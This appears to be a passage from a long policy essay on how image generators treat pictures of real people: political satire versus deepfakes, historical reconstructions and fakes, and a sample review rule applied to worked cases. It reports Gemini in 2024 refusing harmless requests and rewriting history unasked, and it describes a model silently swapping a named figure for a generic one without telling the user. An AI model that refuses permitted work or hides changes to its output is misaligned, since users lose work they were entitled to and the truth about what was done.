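Some people would restrict pictures for looking real, but not for being insulting. The best evidence on their side comes from Wack and colleagues, who sorted a sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election by realism and tone. Of these, 78.3% were unrealistic, such as a candidate drawn as Darth Vader or a superhero, so a rule about realism would not restrict most of the sample. Only 11.6% were both realistic and negative. Wack and colleagues warn that a blanket approach to deepfakes risks treating satire like malicious attacks by foreign actors.

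That count is two years old, though, and it covers items in a database, so it doesn't measure how many people saw or believed each one. Solender quotes a Wesleyan Media Project estimate that advertisers had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated political ads by 11 October 2026. Many of the ads in his article show a realistic likeness of an opponent in an invented scene. Realistic, negative depictions probably make up a larger share of what voters see now.

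The opposing view is that a picture can do harm without fooling anyone. Experiments support it. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), which covers 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, found that implausible deepfakes were less credible than plausible ones but did more damage to the politician's standing. *Beyond Credibility*, which reports an experiment with 802 participants, found that a deepfake with low credibility still left people with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician.

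The largest of the three studies had over 3,000 participants in the same two countries. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Hameleers and his colleagues showed Americans a fake video of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and showed Dutch participants one of a moderate politician giving an anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than real videos, yet their opinion of both politicians fell, most of all among people who had liked them. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the reputations. Dan's study gives more reason for hope about fact-checks, so their effect remains an open question.

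In Hameleers's fakes, the politician's words were implausible, but the footage looked real. These results are therefore a good reason to be strict about realistic pictures of unlikely scenes, which a reviewer might otherwise approve because they seem absurd. They are a weaker argument for banning insults. Nobody in these experiments saw an ink caricature, such as a president drawn as a toddler, so the results don't show that one does the same damage.

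A fall in a politician's ratings matters if it comes from a false belief about what the politician said or did. The fall isn't necessarily a harm in itself, because cartoonists want people to think less of the politicians they draw, and a rule that prevented this would prevent political satire. Most of the effect in the largest study faded within a week, but if a candidate's opponents release a fake the day before the vote, the effect may not fade in time.

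A better case for limiting some demeaning pictures doesn't depend on ratings. Solender describes an advertisement against Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, with a fabricated family photograph that included four women in niqabs. Its makers disclosed the use of AI in writing and aloud. A viewer who knew the photograph was fake could still absorb the suggestion that there is something sinister about such a family. A rule against attacking people for their religion or race can cover pictures like this in any style, and a rule against sexual humiliation can also apply regardless of style. Neither rule requires the reviewer to decide whether a president deserves to be depicted as a toddler, which is the sort of judgement about taste that the Supreme Court refused to leave to juries in *Hustler v. Falwell*.

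The hardest objection to limiting realism is that some satire, such as parody of news photographs, needs it. Part of the pleasure is that the viewer briefly believes the picture, and someone who has just believed something ridiculous about a politician may also realize that it wouldn't have surprised them much if it were true. A cartoon can't have this effect because nobody believes it.

A little evidence suggests that realistic satire can do some good. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which 1,346 people each watched one of four videos of Trump. In one deepfake he seriously retracted false statements about wind energy, and in another he retracted them with cutting, satirical humour. The school's main conclusion is that funny deepfakes can reduce belief in misinformation. This shows that satire can work through a realistic fake, but not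 that the realism is necessary.

The usual reply is that satire works well without realism, and the superheroes and villains of 2024 suggest that many people agree. A satirist can also keep the photographic style and put something impossible at the centre of the picture, like the forty-foot lobbyist. Farid told CNN that, for viewers, seeing a candidate read his own tweets "lands differently" from reading them, and that one could reasonably call this deceptive even if the tweets are real.

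A Texas primary advertisement shows how hard it is to make satire both realistic and safe. Ken Paxton's campaign made an AI video of his opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with Crockett, a Democrat, to suggest that they were "perfectly in step". Reuters counts it among the more obviously fake AI videos, and small print at the end labeled it satire. The dance is a decent visual metaphor, and the narration would make that clear to most viewers. Without the narration, they would see only two politicians dancing at an event, as politicians sometimes do.

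A drawback of limiting realism is that it rules out the hoax that the satirist reveals the next day, which is an old and sometimes brilliant form. A newspaper that prints such a hoax can publish the correction to the same readers, but a company that runs an image generator can't, because it doesn't know where the picture went or whether the user ever intended to admit the hoax. That seems a good enough reason for a generator to refuse, though a human satirist with an audience may reasonably publish one.

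### The toddler and the envelope, one change at a time

The toddler president (A) passes easily. The cash envelope (B) fails every question except the one about public conduct.

Each row below makes one change to the original request and leaves everything else as it was.

| Request | Answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Toddler president, as asked** | **Allowed** | An obvious cartoon about how he governs |
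| A photograph instead of a cartoon | Refused, or drawn as a cartoon | Could pass for a real childhood photograph |
| The toddler holds a sack marked with a real donor's name and an invented sum | Allowed without the writing | A specific false fact, even in a drawing |
| A private neighbour in place of the president | Refused without the neighbour's permission | No public conduct to comment on |
| **B. Cash envelope, as asked** | **Refused** | A believable photograph of a crime |
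| "AI-generated" in small type in the corner | Refused | Easy to miss and easy to crop out |
| An ink drawing instead of a photograph | Allowed | Readers take it as opinion |
| An envelope the size of a car | Allowed | Impossible, and hard to crop out without losing the bribe |
| A bag of groceries instead of cash | Probably allowed | Nothing discreditable |
| An invented candidate | Allowed, if the face matches no real one | No real person |

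The reason to refuse a photorealistic image of a president as a toddler is that it could pass for a real childhood photo, especially with a caption such as "newly found family photo." If the user also asks for the toddler to be signing a bill in the Oval Office with adult aides around him, the scene is clearly impossible, though the checks that protect children might still block it.

Allowing the ink drawing of the bribe is more debatable, because it still shows a named candidate taking money. Cartoonists have long used envelopes and bags of cash as shorthand for donors' influence, and most readers understand that the artist didn't witness the scene. If the drawing adds a date, a sum and the payer's name, it becomes a factual accusation, and the reviewer should treat it like the toddler's sack.

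The picture of a candidate carrying groceries is only "probably" allowed because a news picture of an invented event can mislead voters even when it's flattering. A picture of her handing food to flood victims she never visited would be worse than one of her carrying her own shopping home.

The size of the envelope is the least settled of these changes. In a photorealistic image, an envelope as big as a car is a joke, while one that fits in a hand is an accusation. Some viewers would find a suitcase-sized envelope bulging with cash absurd and others would believe it, and two careful reviewers could disagree about it.

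## Judging scenes from an altered past

Viewers find it harder to judge whether a scene could have happened when it is set in the past, because they have to know the period. Anyone can see that a forty-foot lobbyist is invented, but far fewer people know whether a civil rights leader ever met a particular governor. How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Some users want the past shown as it was, some want it openly changed, and a few want a change that nobody will notice.

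### Four kinds of historical request

A *reconstruction* shows a real event that nobody photographed, such as Lincoln delivering the Gettysburg Address. The request is honest, but the generator may get the details it fills in wrong. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) examined 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in ten periods, made by three open-source models. Its automated check for anachronisms flagged 25% of the 1930s pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, the worst of the three models. One model drew a laptop in a 1930s scene. The check agreed with human judges only 75% of the time, and newer generators probably do better. But most viewers would miss a smaller mistake, such as the wrong buttons on a uniform.

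The study also found that between 73% and 82% of each model's pictures of the 1910s and 1930s looked like black-and-white photographs, although the prompts didn't mention a style. Someone who innocently asks for "a person listening to music in the 1930s" may therefore get what looks like an archive photograph, and better accuracy won't prevent this. A generator can reduce the risk by drawing or painting reconstructions unless the user asks for a photograph, and by listing which details are guesses. It should also check the style of the finished picture, because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that instructions in the prompt often failed to override a model's default style.

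An *open anachronism*, such as Lincoln's smartphone, puts something in the past that plainly doesn't belong there. Some viewers accept the scene anyway. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini image model to insert modern objects into 1,600 photographs from 1870 to 1929. Three people then judged whether each scene in a sample fitted its stated time and place. They noticed nearly all the inserted objects, yet accepted about 11% of the altered scenes in which they had seen one. Three people are too few for a precise figure, but they were looking carefully, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

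The choice of object matters too. The researchers also tested 18 AI models, which on average rejected 60% of the scenes in which they had spotted a helicopter but only 20% of those in which they had spotted a traffic cone. A generator should make the anachronism large, central and unmistakably modern, such as a smartphone in Lincoln's hand rather than a zip on his coat.

*Stated alternative history* gives an event a different outcome, such as a Soviet cosmonaut planting the first flag on the Moon in 1969. The user says in the prompt that it didn't happen, but later viewers won't see the prompt. Nearly everyone knows who landed on the Moon first, so that picture needs little explanation. But if a picture shows the losing side winning a minor battle, or a governor signing a bill he actually vetoed, most viewers will take it for ordinary history. Small changes to the past are therefore more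 deceptive than large ones. The generator can present the scene as a film poster or a book cover, which people expect to be fiction.

*Invented evidence* is a picture made to look like a surviving record of something that never happened. The "1963 press photograph" of King with the governor is an example. Accurate details, such as the right car and film grain, make this kind of picture worse because they make viewers more likely to believe it. The generator should refuse to make the picture look like an archival record and offer the scene in another form.

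A user can turn any of the other three into invented evidence with a few extra words. The Gettysburg reconstruction becomes a forgery once the user asks for scratches, a faded border and a library stamp. Users often add such details in a later message, so a system that checks only the first request will miss them.

### Gemini's soldiers and founders

In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated images that altered history when users hadn't asked for that. Google had added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of the month. Image generators tend to draw white people unless the prompt specifies otherwise. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with prompts such as "a doctor", 90% of the people it drew were white. Companies tried to correct this by instructing their models to vary people's appearance.

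Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and the model did so even when this was historically inaccurate. Some of the Nazi-era German soldiers it generated were Black, as were some Vikings, and its images of America's founders were similarly varied. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over these inaccuracies and over Gemini's apparent refusal to make pictures of white people.

Google paused Gemini's generation of all pictures of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, blamed two mistakes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had failed to allow for requests that clearly should not show a range of people, and the model had become much more cautious than intended, refusing harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive. Michigan Public reported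 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures.

Raghavan also sensibly writes in his post that someone who asks for a person walking a dog may well want a range of people, but someone who asks for people in a particular historical setting should get an accurate picture. Accuracy is the right default when a user wants the past as it was, because the user may treat the picture as information. A pupil who asked Gemini to show the founders had no way of knowing that it had changed their appearance.

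This default does not justify refusing a user who asks for a change. The musical *Hamilton* casts Black, Latino and Asian American actors as the founders, and a user who asks for a poster with similar casting should get one, because that user already knows how the picture departs from the historical record.

Other companies had the same problem. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) gives DALL·E 3's pictures of the Founding Fathers as an example. The paper tests two ways of prompting image models for diversity, using historical events whose participants are known. On average, these prompts nearly tripled the gap between the diversity in the pictures and the diversity of the real participants, and cut factual accuracy by 11%. The paper proposes looking up who was present and giving the model that information before it generates a picture.

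Looking up the facts is safer than a blanket rule against showing non-white people in Nazi uniforms. During the Second World War the German army raised an Indian Legion, largely from prisoners of war, so an accurate picture of it shows Indian men in German uniform. A filter that blocked such pictures in response to the Gemini episode would also have falsified history.

A year later, OpenAI included a test for "ahistorical and unrealistic bias" in its safety document for GPT-4o's image generator. Willison thought the test seemed inspired by Gemini's mistakes. OpenAI used prompts such as "the founding fathers", which don't state people's race or sex but make both predictable, and measured how often the people in the images matched the prediction. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and the new model scored 97%, which OpenAI regarded as close to the most the test could measure.

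The test covers only who appears in a picture, not their clothes, their surroundings or whether the event took place, so a model could score 100% and still make the King photograph. OpenAI has also stopped publishing the result. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the document it issued for Images 2.5 in September includes this score.

Google brought back pictures of people in August 2024, at first for paying users. There is little public evidence of how well Gemini draws history now. The closest evidence is from Park and colleagues, who tested whether models can recognise an altered scene, not whether they can draw an accurate one. Once they had spotted the modern object, two Gemini 2.5 models rejected 91% and 92% of the altered scenes. They did better than the other 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o at 74%, and slightly better than the three people tested. Those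 Gemini models are already old, but their scores suggest that Google could use a model to check finished pictures for anachronisms, provided the model can tell a mistake from an anachronism the user wanted.

### Invented archive pictures

Holocaust memorials have probably dealt with more fake archive pictures than anyone else. UNESCO's *AI and the Holocaust* (2024) warned that AI could invent facts, help people falsify evidence and erode public trust in authentic records. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, added in *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* that young people find such images especially convincing.

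By the summer of 2025, fake scenes from Auschwitz were circulating widely. Many users could tell they were fake, but others could not, according to DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025). OECD's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Cause Distress and Distort History on Social Media* (2025) records that in August the BBC traced some of them to spammers who were making money from the posts. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reports that a Facebook page called "90's History" posted an AI-generated portrait of a victim, Helena Waterman-de Jong, in place of a verified photograph that the Auschwitz Memorial had published.

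In the open letter *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte, 2026), German memorials and archives attributed these distortions to content farms seeking clicks and advertising revenue, and to revisionists seeking to dilute the facts or swap victims and perpetrators. They asked platforms to look for such content without waiting for complaints, let users report it as misinformation, stop paying the accounts responsible and label all AI-made posts. CTV News reported that Germany's government joined them in demanding action.

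The motive behind a picture is rarely clear from the picture alone. Historian Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the Buchenwald memorial, told CBS News about images of seemingly "well-fed prisoners", which suggest that the camps weren't so bad. A filter for violence or hatred would not flag them. But a content farm might post the same images only because healthy faces get more clicks.

The fakes also affect people who are still alive. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, August 2026) describes a Facebook post about Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland who escaped the death camps as a child, with a vintage-looking portrait supposedly of him aged eight. "The photograph is not of me," he said. The boy wasn't wearing the glasses Kraus wore at that age, and the text gave the wrong birthplace and falsely placed him in Auschwitz. Other posts showed invented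 portraits of Olga Horak, who survived five camps and died in 2024. Her grandson said the girl was "absolutely not my grandmother".

A rule about likeness would not have stopped these portraits, because they don't resemble the people named. The spammer may have asked only for a black-and-white portrait of a boy in the 1940s and added Kraus's name afterwards. A generator can't refuse every such request without also refusing novelists and film-makers. But it can refuse when a user requests a photograph and mentions a real victim or a camp, and its operator can look for accounts that make such portraits in bulk.

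Platforms label only some AI-generated fakes of historical scenes. For *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin (2026) collected 100 fake posts between June and August, most of them about the Neuengamme camp near Hamburg. Facebook had labelled 34% of the posts as AI-generated, but only 16% of the videos. The still pictures mostly imitated historical photographs. The sample is small and mostly covers one camp, and Possin could include only fakes he recognised.

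Most of these posts told hopeful stories of liberation and solidarity. The memorials object mainly that such pictures make viewers doubt authentic documents as well. They base this on observation, not an experiment, but the worry is reasonable. If half the liberation photographs in someone's feed are fake, that person has reason to distrust the other half. A defender could call the pictures reconstructions, since Allied soldiers did free prisoners, and could add that a touching picture may interest people who would never visit an archive. But an obvious drawing of a liberation could also move people, without making them doubt real photographs.

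### Changing history for teaching and art

The memorials write in the same letter that AI can be used effectively in historical and political education.

Counterfactual pictures can show a class that events might have gone differently, which is often hard to see in a textbook that moves from one outcome to the next. A teacher could show pupils a picture of a Confederate victory parade in Washington and ask what would have had to happen differently for the parade to take place. The exercise works only if the pupils know that the parade never happened, so it works just as well if the generator draws the scene as an engraving or writes "What if?" across a banner.

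Novelists have long put real people into altered history. In *The Plot Against America*, Philip Roth has the aviator Charles Lindbergh win the presidency in 1940 and bring the United States closer to Nazi Germany. This is a serious accusation against a real man, even in fiction, and Roth ended the book with a chronology of what its main figures really did. An image generator could similarly add, beneath any altered scene it makes, a sentence about what really happened. The sentence will be lost when someone copies the picture, but it will help the person who asked for it.

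Some art needs archive styling. The film *Forrest Gump* inserts Tom Hanks into news footage from June 1963, in which Governor George Wallace stands in a doorway of the University of Alabama to keep two Black students out. The scene wouldn't work as a cartoon. It deceives almost nobody because the audience recognises Hanks, whose presence shows that the footage was altered, just as Lincoln's phone shows that his image was. This is a good argument against banning the archive style outright, but it doesn't support a request for the style with no sign of the change.

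A harder objection is that people may remember the picture and forget that it was invented. The experiments on political deepfakes give this some support, since viewers kept a false belief from a video they had found hard to believe. That is a reason to make the change prominent and show pupils the real photograph alongside it, but not much of a reason to refuse the engraving, because history books have always contained imagined scenes.

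### Trump and John F. Kennedy Jr.

An impossible scene can still deceive people who believe it could happen. John F. Kennedy Jr., President Kennedy's son, died in a plane crash in 1999. Some followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump secretly fights a criminal elite, believe that Kennedy Jr. faked his death and will return as Trump's ally. On 13 October 2026 a TikTok account posted a picture of the two men walking together, with the caption "The mask is about to come off".

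Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two detectors rated the picture at least 99% likely to contain AI-generated content. Detectors make mistakes, so the original photograph is better evidence. *The New York Times* published it in June 2025, and it shows Trump alone.

Kennedy died in 1999, so most people would recognize his presence in the picture as a clear sign of invention, like a smartphone at Gettysburg. People who expect him to return see it as proof that they were right. The rest of the picture comes from a real news photograph, which makes it more convincing. Lead Stories didn't measure how many people believed the post, and those who did probably already expected him to return. A picture can still strengthen a belief and give people who hold it something to show others.

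A reviewer who asks whether a scene could have happened should also ask whether a sizeable group thinks it did. Most viewers would take a photorealistic picture of Neil Armstrong resting between takes on a film set as a joke, but people who think the Moon landings were faked would take it as evidence. For a request like this, the generator should offer a cartoon or add a detail that makes sense only as a joke, such as a director in a spacesuit shouting at the Earth. It has no reason to refuse a painting of Kennedy as he might have looked in his sixties.

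### What should move the answer

Six factors matter most. The table applies them to the Lincoln and King requests as originally worded.

| Factor | C. Lincoln's phone | D. King and governor |
|---|---|---|
| **Time elapsed** | More than 160 years | About 60 years |
| **Living survivors** | None | King's family and many people who marched with him |
| **Atrocity** | Set at a war cemetery, but the joke isn't about the dead | Segregation, which its defenders enforced with violence |
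| **Existing denial** | None that the picture would feed | Some people play down how fiercely officials resisted civil rights |
| **Archive styling** | Looks like a photograph, but claims no date or source | Claims to be a press photograph from 1963 |
| **Visible change** | The phone | None |

Whether a picture looks like an archival record and whether it visibly shows what was changed should decide most cases. If it looks like a surviving record and nothing in it shows the change, the generator should refuse that version, however long ago the event took place. The other four factors determine how obvious the sign of a change has to be, and occasionally whether any sign is enough. A photorealistic image of an Auschwitz prisoner taking a selfie would fool nobody, but a generator should still refuse to make it because it mocks the victims.

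Time is the least reliable of the six. As it passes, the harm to individuals shrinks, which is why jokes about Julius Caesar are safe, but the people who can correct the record also die. Peter Kraus could say that the boy in the picture wasn't him. In fifty years nobody will be able to say so from memory, and a fake portrait will have to be checked against whatever documents survive. A company that relaxes its rule a fixed number of years after a death would do so just as the last witnesses are dying.

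People can begin denying an event while it is still recent. Alimardani and Rigot open *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) with the American strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They argue that generative AI lets every side in a war "trade documented reality for permanent doubt". A generator should therefore treat a request for a photograph of last month's massacre at least as strictly as a request for one from 1944. It should be just as careful with a picture that shows the street where the massacre happened as peaceful.

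An image generator can show Lincoln with a smartphone because the picture is obviously a joke. If the user then asks for a stained border and a note saying that an archive found the photographic plate last year, the generator should leave those out unless the joke would still be obvious.

The King photograph fails on both of the deciding factors, and the other four strengthen the case against it. A picture of King laughing with a governor like George Wallace, in the year Wallace stood in the doorway at the University of Alabama, would suggest that the conflict was partly for show. The generator should refuse to make the photograph even if King's estate approves. It can offer a charcoal drawing, or a poster for an imaginary play about the meeting. If the user wants King with someone he really met, such as Malcolm X in March 1964, the generator should point to the real photographs before making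 a substitute.

Giving King a smartphone would not solve the problem, because someone could crop it out and the picture would still show a meeting that never happened. Without the phone, the Lincoln picture would still be a fake photograph, but it would show him in a place where he really stood.

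## Writing a rule that people and models apply alike

People and models both have to apply a rule about pictures of real people. OpenAI, for example, uses one model to check requests and another to check finished pictures, and people have to settle complaints. If they apply the rule differently, the answer to a request will depend on which of them reviews it. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang partly blamed a lack of clear guidelines for an earlier model's refusals to make a person in a picture heavier.

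### What the companies tell their models

A usage policy sets out what users may not do, while a behaviour specification describes how a company wants its model to act. Of the three companies compared here, OpenAI has the most detailed specification, the Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

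In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version of the Model Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The October 2025 edition is therefore probably still a fair guide to how OpenAI wants its models to treat jokes about real people. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) told models to help with creative work without imposing a neutral point of view. Models could write political material about any politician for a broad audience, but not material designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. They were told to avoid gratuitous abuse unless a user asked for it. Even on request, they could not write insults based on race, religion, sex or disability, and OpenAI drew a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes.

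Those instructions clearly let the user mock the toddler president (A). They don't help much with the cash envelope (B), where OpenAI has to rely on the likeness clause in its usage policies.

Google's Gemini guidelines and xAI's user policy offer less, since neither has a specific rule about satire of real people.

### What the document needs

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a good test for a written rule. One reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as "clearly inside or outside the lines". To pass this test, a rule about real people needs a scope, definitions, questions in a fixed order, a default for doubtful cases, and examples.

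The rule should cover new pictures, edited photographs, and every later change in the same conversation. It should also cover a picture that names a real person without showing their likeness, since a portrait of an invented boy becomes a false record once it carries a survivor's name.

Definitions matter most for words that seem clear without them. Two reviewers may both think they know what "photorealistic" means, then disagree about a blurred security-camera still. It is better to define the word as "looks as if a camera made it", which plainly includes that still, a sepia print and a screenshot of a video call.

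The order of the questions matters because an early answer can settle the case. The question about sexual content should come first, since no later answer could make such a picture acceptable. The question of whether the picture is satire should come late or not at all, because if it comes first, users will learn to type "satire" to get their requests approved.

For doubtful cases, OpenAI's 2025 edition told models to assume good intentions, and never to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. The ban on questioning is right for pictures too, because anyone can claim a good purpose. Assuming good intentions is less useful, because a sincere user can still produce a picture that fools strangers. The default should therefore depend on the picture. When a reviewer can't decide whether people would believe a scene, a drawing is a sensible compromise.

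Context can still help. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new Spec has a subsection on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. If a user wrote ten minutes earlier that she planned to post the picture as genuine, the model should take that into account. But her fake photograph is just as convincing if she has a long history of drawing cartoons.

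OpenAI says it uses a few hard prompts near a boundary as examples, each usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have "overdetermined answers" and so don't help with difficult cases. A likeness rule that illustrated satire with the toddler and deception with the envelope would have the same fault. A better example would show two versions of one picture that differ only in the feature that makes one satire and the other deception.

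### Five possible answers

The system should usually **make the picture as asked**, because any other response takes up the user's time and may spoil the idea. But when the system makes a mistake, nothing reduces the effect.

**Adding a visible mark,** such as "Imagined scene" in large letters across the middle, keeps the photographic style for someone who needs realism but doesn't need to fool anyone, such as a teacher reconstructing the Gettysburg Address. The mark ruins most jokes, and it is a poor safeguard for an image that accuses someone of bribery, because people can edit it out.

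Making the image a drawing removes the suggestion that a camera was there, and nobody can crop the style out. The user keeps the people, the scene and the criticism. But a parody of news photographs loses what made it work, and a drawing leaves any false statement written into the scene intact. Someone could use another tool to make the drawing look like a photograph, but they would have to do that deliberately.

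**The model can remove a false allegation and tell the user it has done so.** For example, it can draw the toddler president's sack of money without the donor's name and the invented sum. This allows a cartoon that would otherwise be refused over one detail. But the model has to decide what is false, and it may not know the latest news. A payment it thinks is invented may have been reported that morning. The message should therefore name the missing detail, and the user should be able to restore it by pointing to a reliable report.

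**Refusals should give a reason.** A model will sometimes have to refuse, because some pictures are unacceptable in any style and some users will reject every alternative. Giving reasons does teach dishonest users a little about what to change, which is the usual objection, but if someone responds by turning a fake photograph into an obvious cartoon, the rule has worked. A bare refusal also misses a chance to help. In one of the 2025 Spec's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI wanted the model to decline the forgery but offer help with the delayed claim, and counted "Sorry, I can't help with that" on its own as a violation.

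The system should tell the user whenever it changes a requested picture. Users can see the change when ChatGPT answers an election prompt with a cartoon, but other changes are much harder to spot. If the model quietly replaces a named governor with a generic man in a suit, a teacher may print the picture with the governor's name underneath, and the system will have created a falsehood that nobody wanted. Users can't contest a change they haven't noticed. The company may also record the request as granted, and so underestimate how often its rule interferes with people's work.

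OpenAI took the same view of a much smaller matter in 2025. If a developer permits only metric units and a user asks how far away the Sun is in miles, the model should say it can't answer in miles. Giving the distance in kilometres without comment counts as misleading the user.

The notice can be short. Since July 2026, ChatGPT has told people who ask for a scene in Stephen King's manner that it can't write in his "exact style", and has offered an original piece built on "small-town dread" instead. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, says OpenAI made this change "quietly". So ChatGPT told each user that it was offering something different from what they had asked for, but users learned of the new rule only when they made a request it barred.

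### Bright lines or judgment

A bright-line rule, such as "No photorealistic pictures of candidates in the 60 days before an election", depends on facts that anyone can check. The alternative is to have reviewers judge each picture.

A bright line appeals mainly because users can predict the answer before they type. OpenAI makes a similar case for specific guidance in general, which it expects to reduce variation across similar prompts. But this line is less clear than it looks, because an election is nearly always coming somewhere, and the company would have to decide whether a school board candidate counts.

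It also seems fairer, because reviewers can't favour their own party when they apply it. It can still affect candidates unequally, since a sitting senator has thousands of genuine photographs to use, while a newcomer may have a handful.

The ban's drawback is that it blocks many harmless pictures. Suppose, with invented figures, that users request 1,000 photorealistic pictures of candidates during those 60 days, and that 100 of the pictures would deceive voters. The ban stops all 100, along with 900 harmless ones. Reviewers who judge both kinds correctly 90% of the time would stop 90 deceptive pictures and block 90 harmless ones. Compared with the reviewers, the ban stops 10 more deceptive pictures and blocks 810 more harmless ones, or 81 for each additional deceptive picture stopped.

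That drawback may be acceptable to stop a fake bribe the night before a vote, but not to stop a fake handshake. It is much smaller if the system makes drawings instead of refusing. The ban would also miss fakes made just outside its sixty-day window and fakes of people who aren't candidates, as Chuck Schumer wasn't when his opponents gave him an AI-generated grin.

Bright lines work best where legitimate uses are rare and mistakes are serious, as with sexual images of real people. For most satire, judgment is better, provided the company records its decisions and follows them. OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs something like case law to supplement it. Another approach is to rely more on the model's character. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Good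 character may well help with unforeseen requests, but a user who wants to challenge a refusal needs a rule to cite.

### A sample rule

This version is for both human reviewers and models.

1. Apply this rule to any picture that shows or names a real person, and apply it again after every edit.
2. Refuse if the picture is sexual, attacks people for a trait such as race or religion, or mocks the victims of an atrocity. No style, purpose or permission changes this.
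3. If the person is living and private, or you can't tell whether they are private, go on only if the user says the person agreed and the picture doesn't humiliate them. Otherwise refuse.
4. If the person has opted out, don't make the picture look like a photograph. Office-holders and candidates can't opt out of pictures of their public conduct.
5. Imagine a stranger who sees the picture without its caption. If they wouldn't take it for a record of something that happened, keep the style the user asked for, unless line 4 forbids it.
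6. If they would, consider whether their mistake could affect someone's reputation, a vote or the historical record. If it could, make a drawing. If not, keep the style, subject to line 4, and put a visible mark across the picture.
7. In any style, leave out invented details that turn comment into a factual accusation, such as a payer's name or a sum. Leave false dates, credits and archive stamps out of invented scenes.
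8. If you are unsure about line 5 or 6, make a drawing.
9. Tell the user in one sentence what you changed and why. If they won't accept the change, refuse and give the reason.
10. Check that you would give the same answer if only the person's party, country or sex were different.

Applied to the four requests, it gives these answers:

| Request | Deciding lines | Answer | Message to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
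| **A. Toddler president** | 5 | As asked | None needed |
| **B. Cash envelope** | 5 and 6 | Ink drawing | "I've drawn this, because a photograph could pass for evidence of a real bribe." |
| **C. Lincoln's phone** | 5 | As asked, with the phone easy to see | None needed |
| **D. King and governor** | 5, 6 and 7 | Charcoal drawing with no date or press credit | "This meeting never took place, so I've drawn it instead of imitating a 1963 press photograph." |

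If the user asking for the envelope insists on a photograph, line 9 leads to a refusal.

The examples given with the rule should fall close to the boundaries it sets. In each row below, the second request changes one feature of the first.

| Line | First request | Changed request |
|---|---|---|
| **3. Private people** | Cartoon of a teachers' union leader blocking a school bus: as asked | The same cartoon of one teacher, from a photograph the user uploaded: refused unless she agreed |
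| **5. Belief** | Photorealistic finance minister juggling three full-size houses: as asked | The minister holding the keys to three houses: drawing |
| **6. Consequences** | Photorealistic candidate buying a coffee: visible mark | The candidate handing coffee to striking nurses: drawing |
| **7. Accusations** | Ink drawing of a mayor in a property developer's pocket: as asked | The same drawing with a real developer's name and an invented "$40,000" on the pocket: drawn without the writing |
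| **7. Archive marks** | Painting of Churchill receiving a German envoy in 1940: as asked | The same painting with a false museum stamp: painted without the stamp |

The coffee examples are the most debatable, because serving coffee to nurses is kind, but a flattering fake can mislead voters too.

### The same joke about someone else

The last line of the sample rule asks for consistency, and reviewers need examples of that as well. The 2025 Spec includes a simple one, in which two students, Mike and Maria, hand in identical proofs and should get identical marks. These are equivalents for pictures:

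| What differs | Paired requests | Answer to both |
|---|---|---|
| **Party** | Ink cartoon of the Republican / Democratic leader in the Senate as a donor's puppet | As asked |
| **Party** | News photograph of a Republican / Democratic governor asleep at a flood briefing | Drawing |
| **Country** | News photograph of the president of France / Kenya accepting a gold watch from an arms dealer | Drawing |
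| **Sex** | Cartoon of a male / female prime minister as a crying baby | As asked |
| **Sex** | Photograph of a male / female senator in swimwear on a lobbyist's yacht | Drawing if the pose is ordinary, refusal if it is sexual |

The two people have to be comparable in other ways. If a court has convicted one governor of corruption and the other has a clean record, different answers to a request for a bribery cartoon may be fair. Identical wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. "Topless" describes an ordinary beach photograph of a man, but many viewers would see the same picture of a woman as sexual. Swimwear is a better test, though reviewers may still be tempted to treat the man as a joke and the woman as a scandal.

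The answer may depend on the law where the user lives, but it should not depend on the nationality of the person in the picture. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models to disclose when a local law forced them to leave something out, including what type of content they omitted and why.

### Checking that reviewers agree

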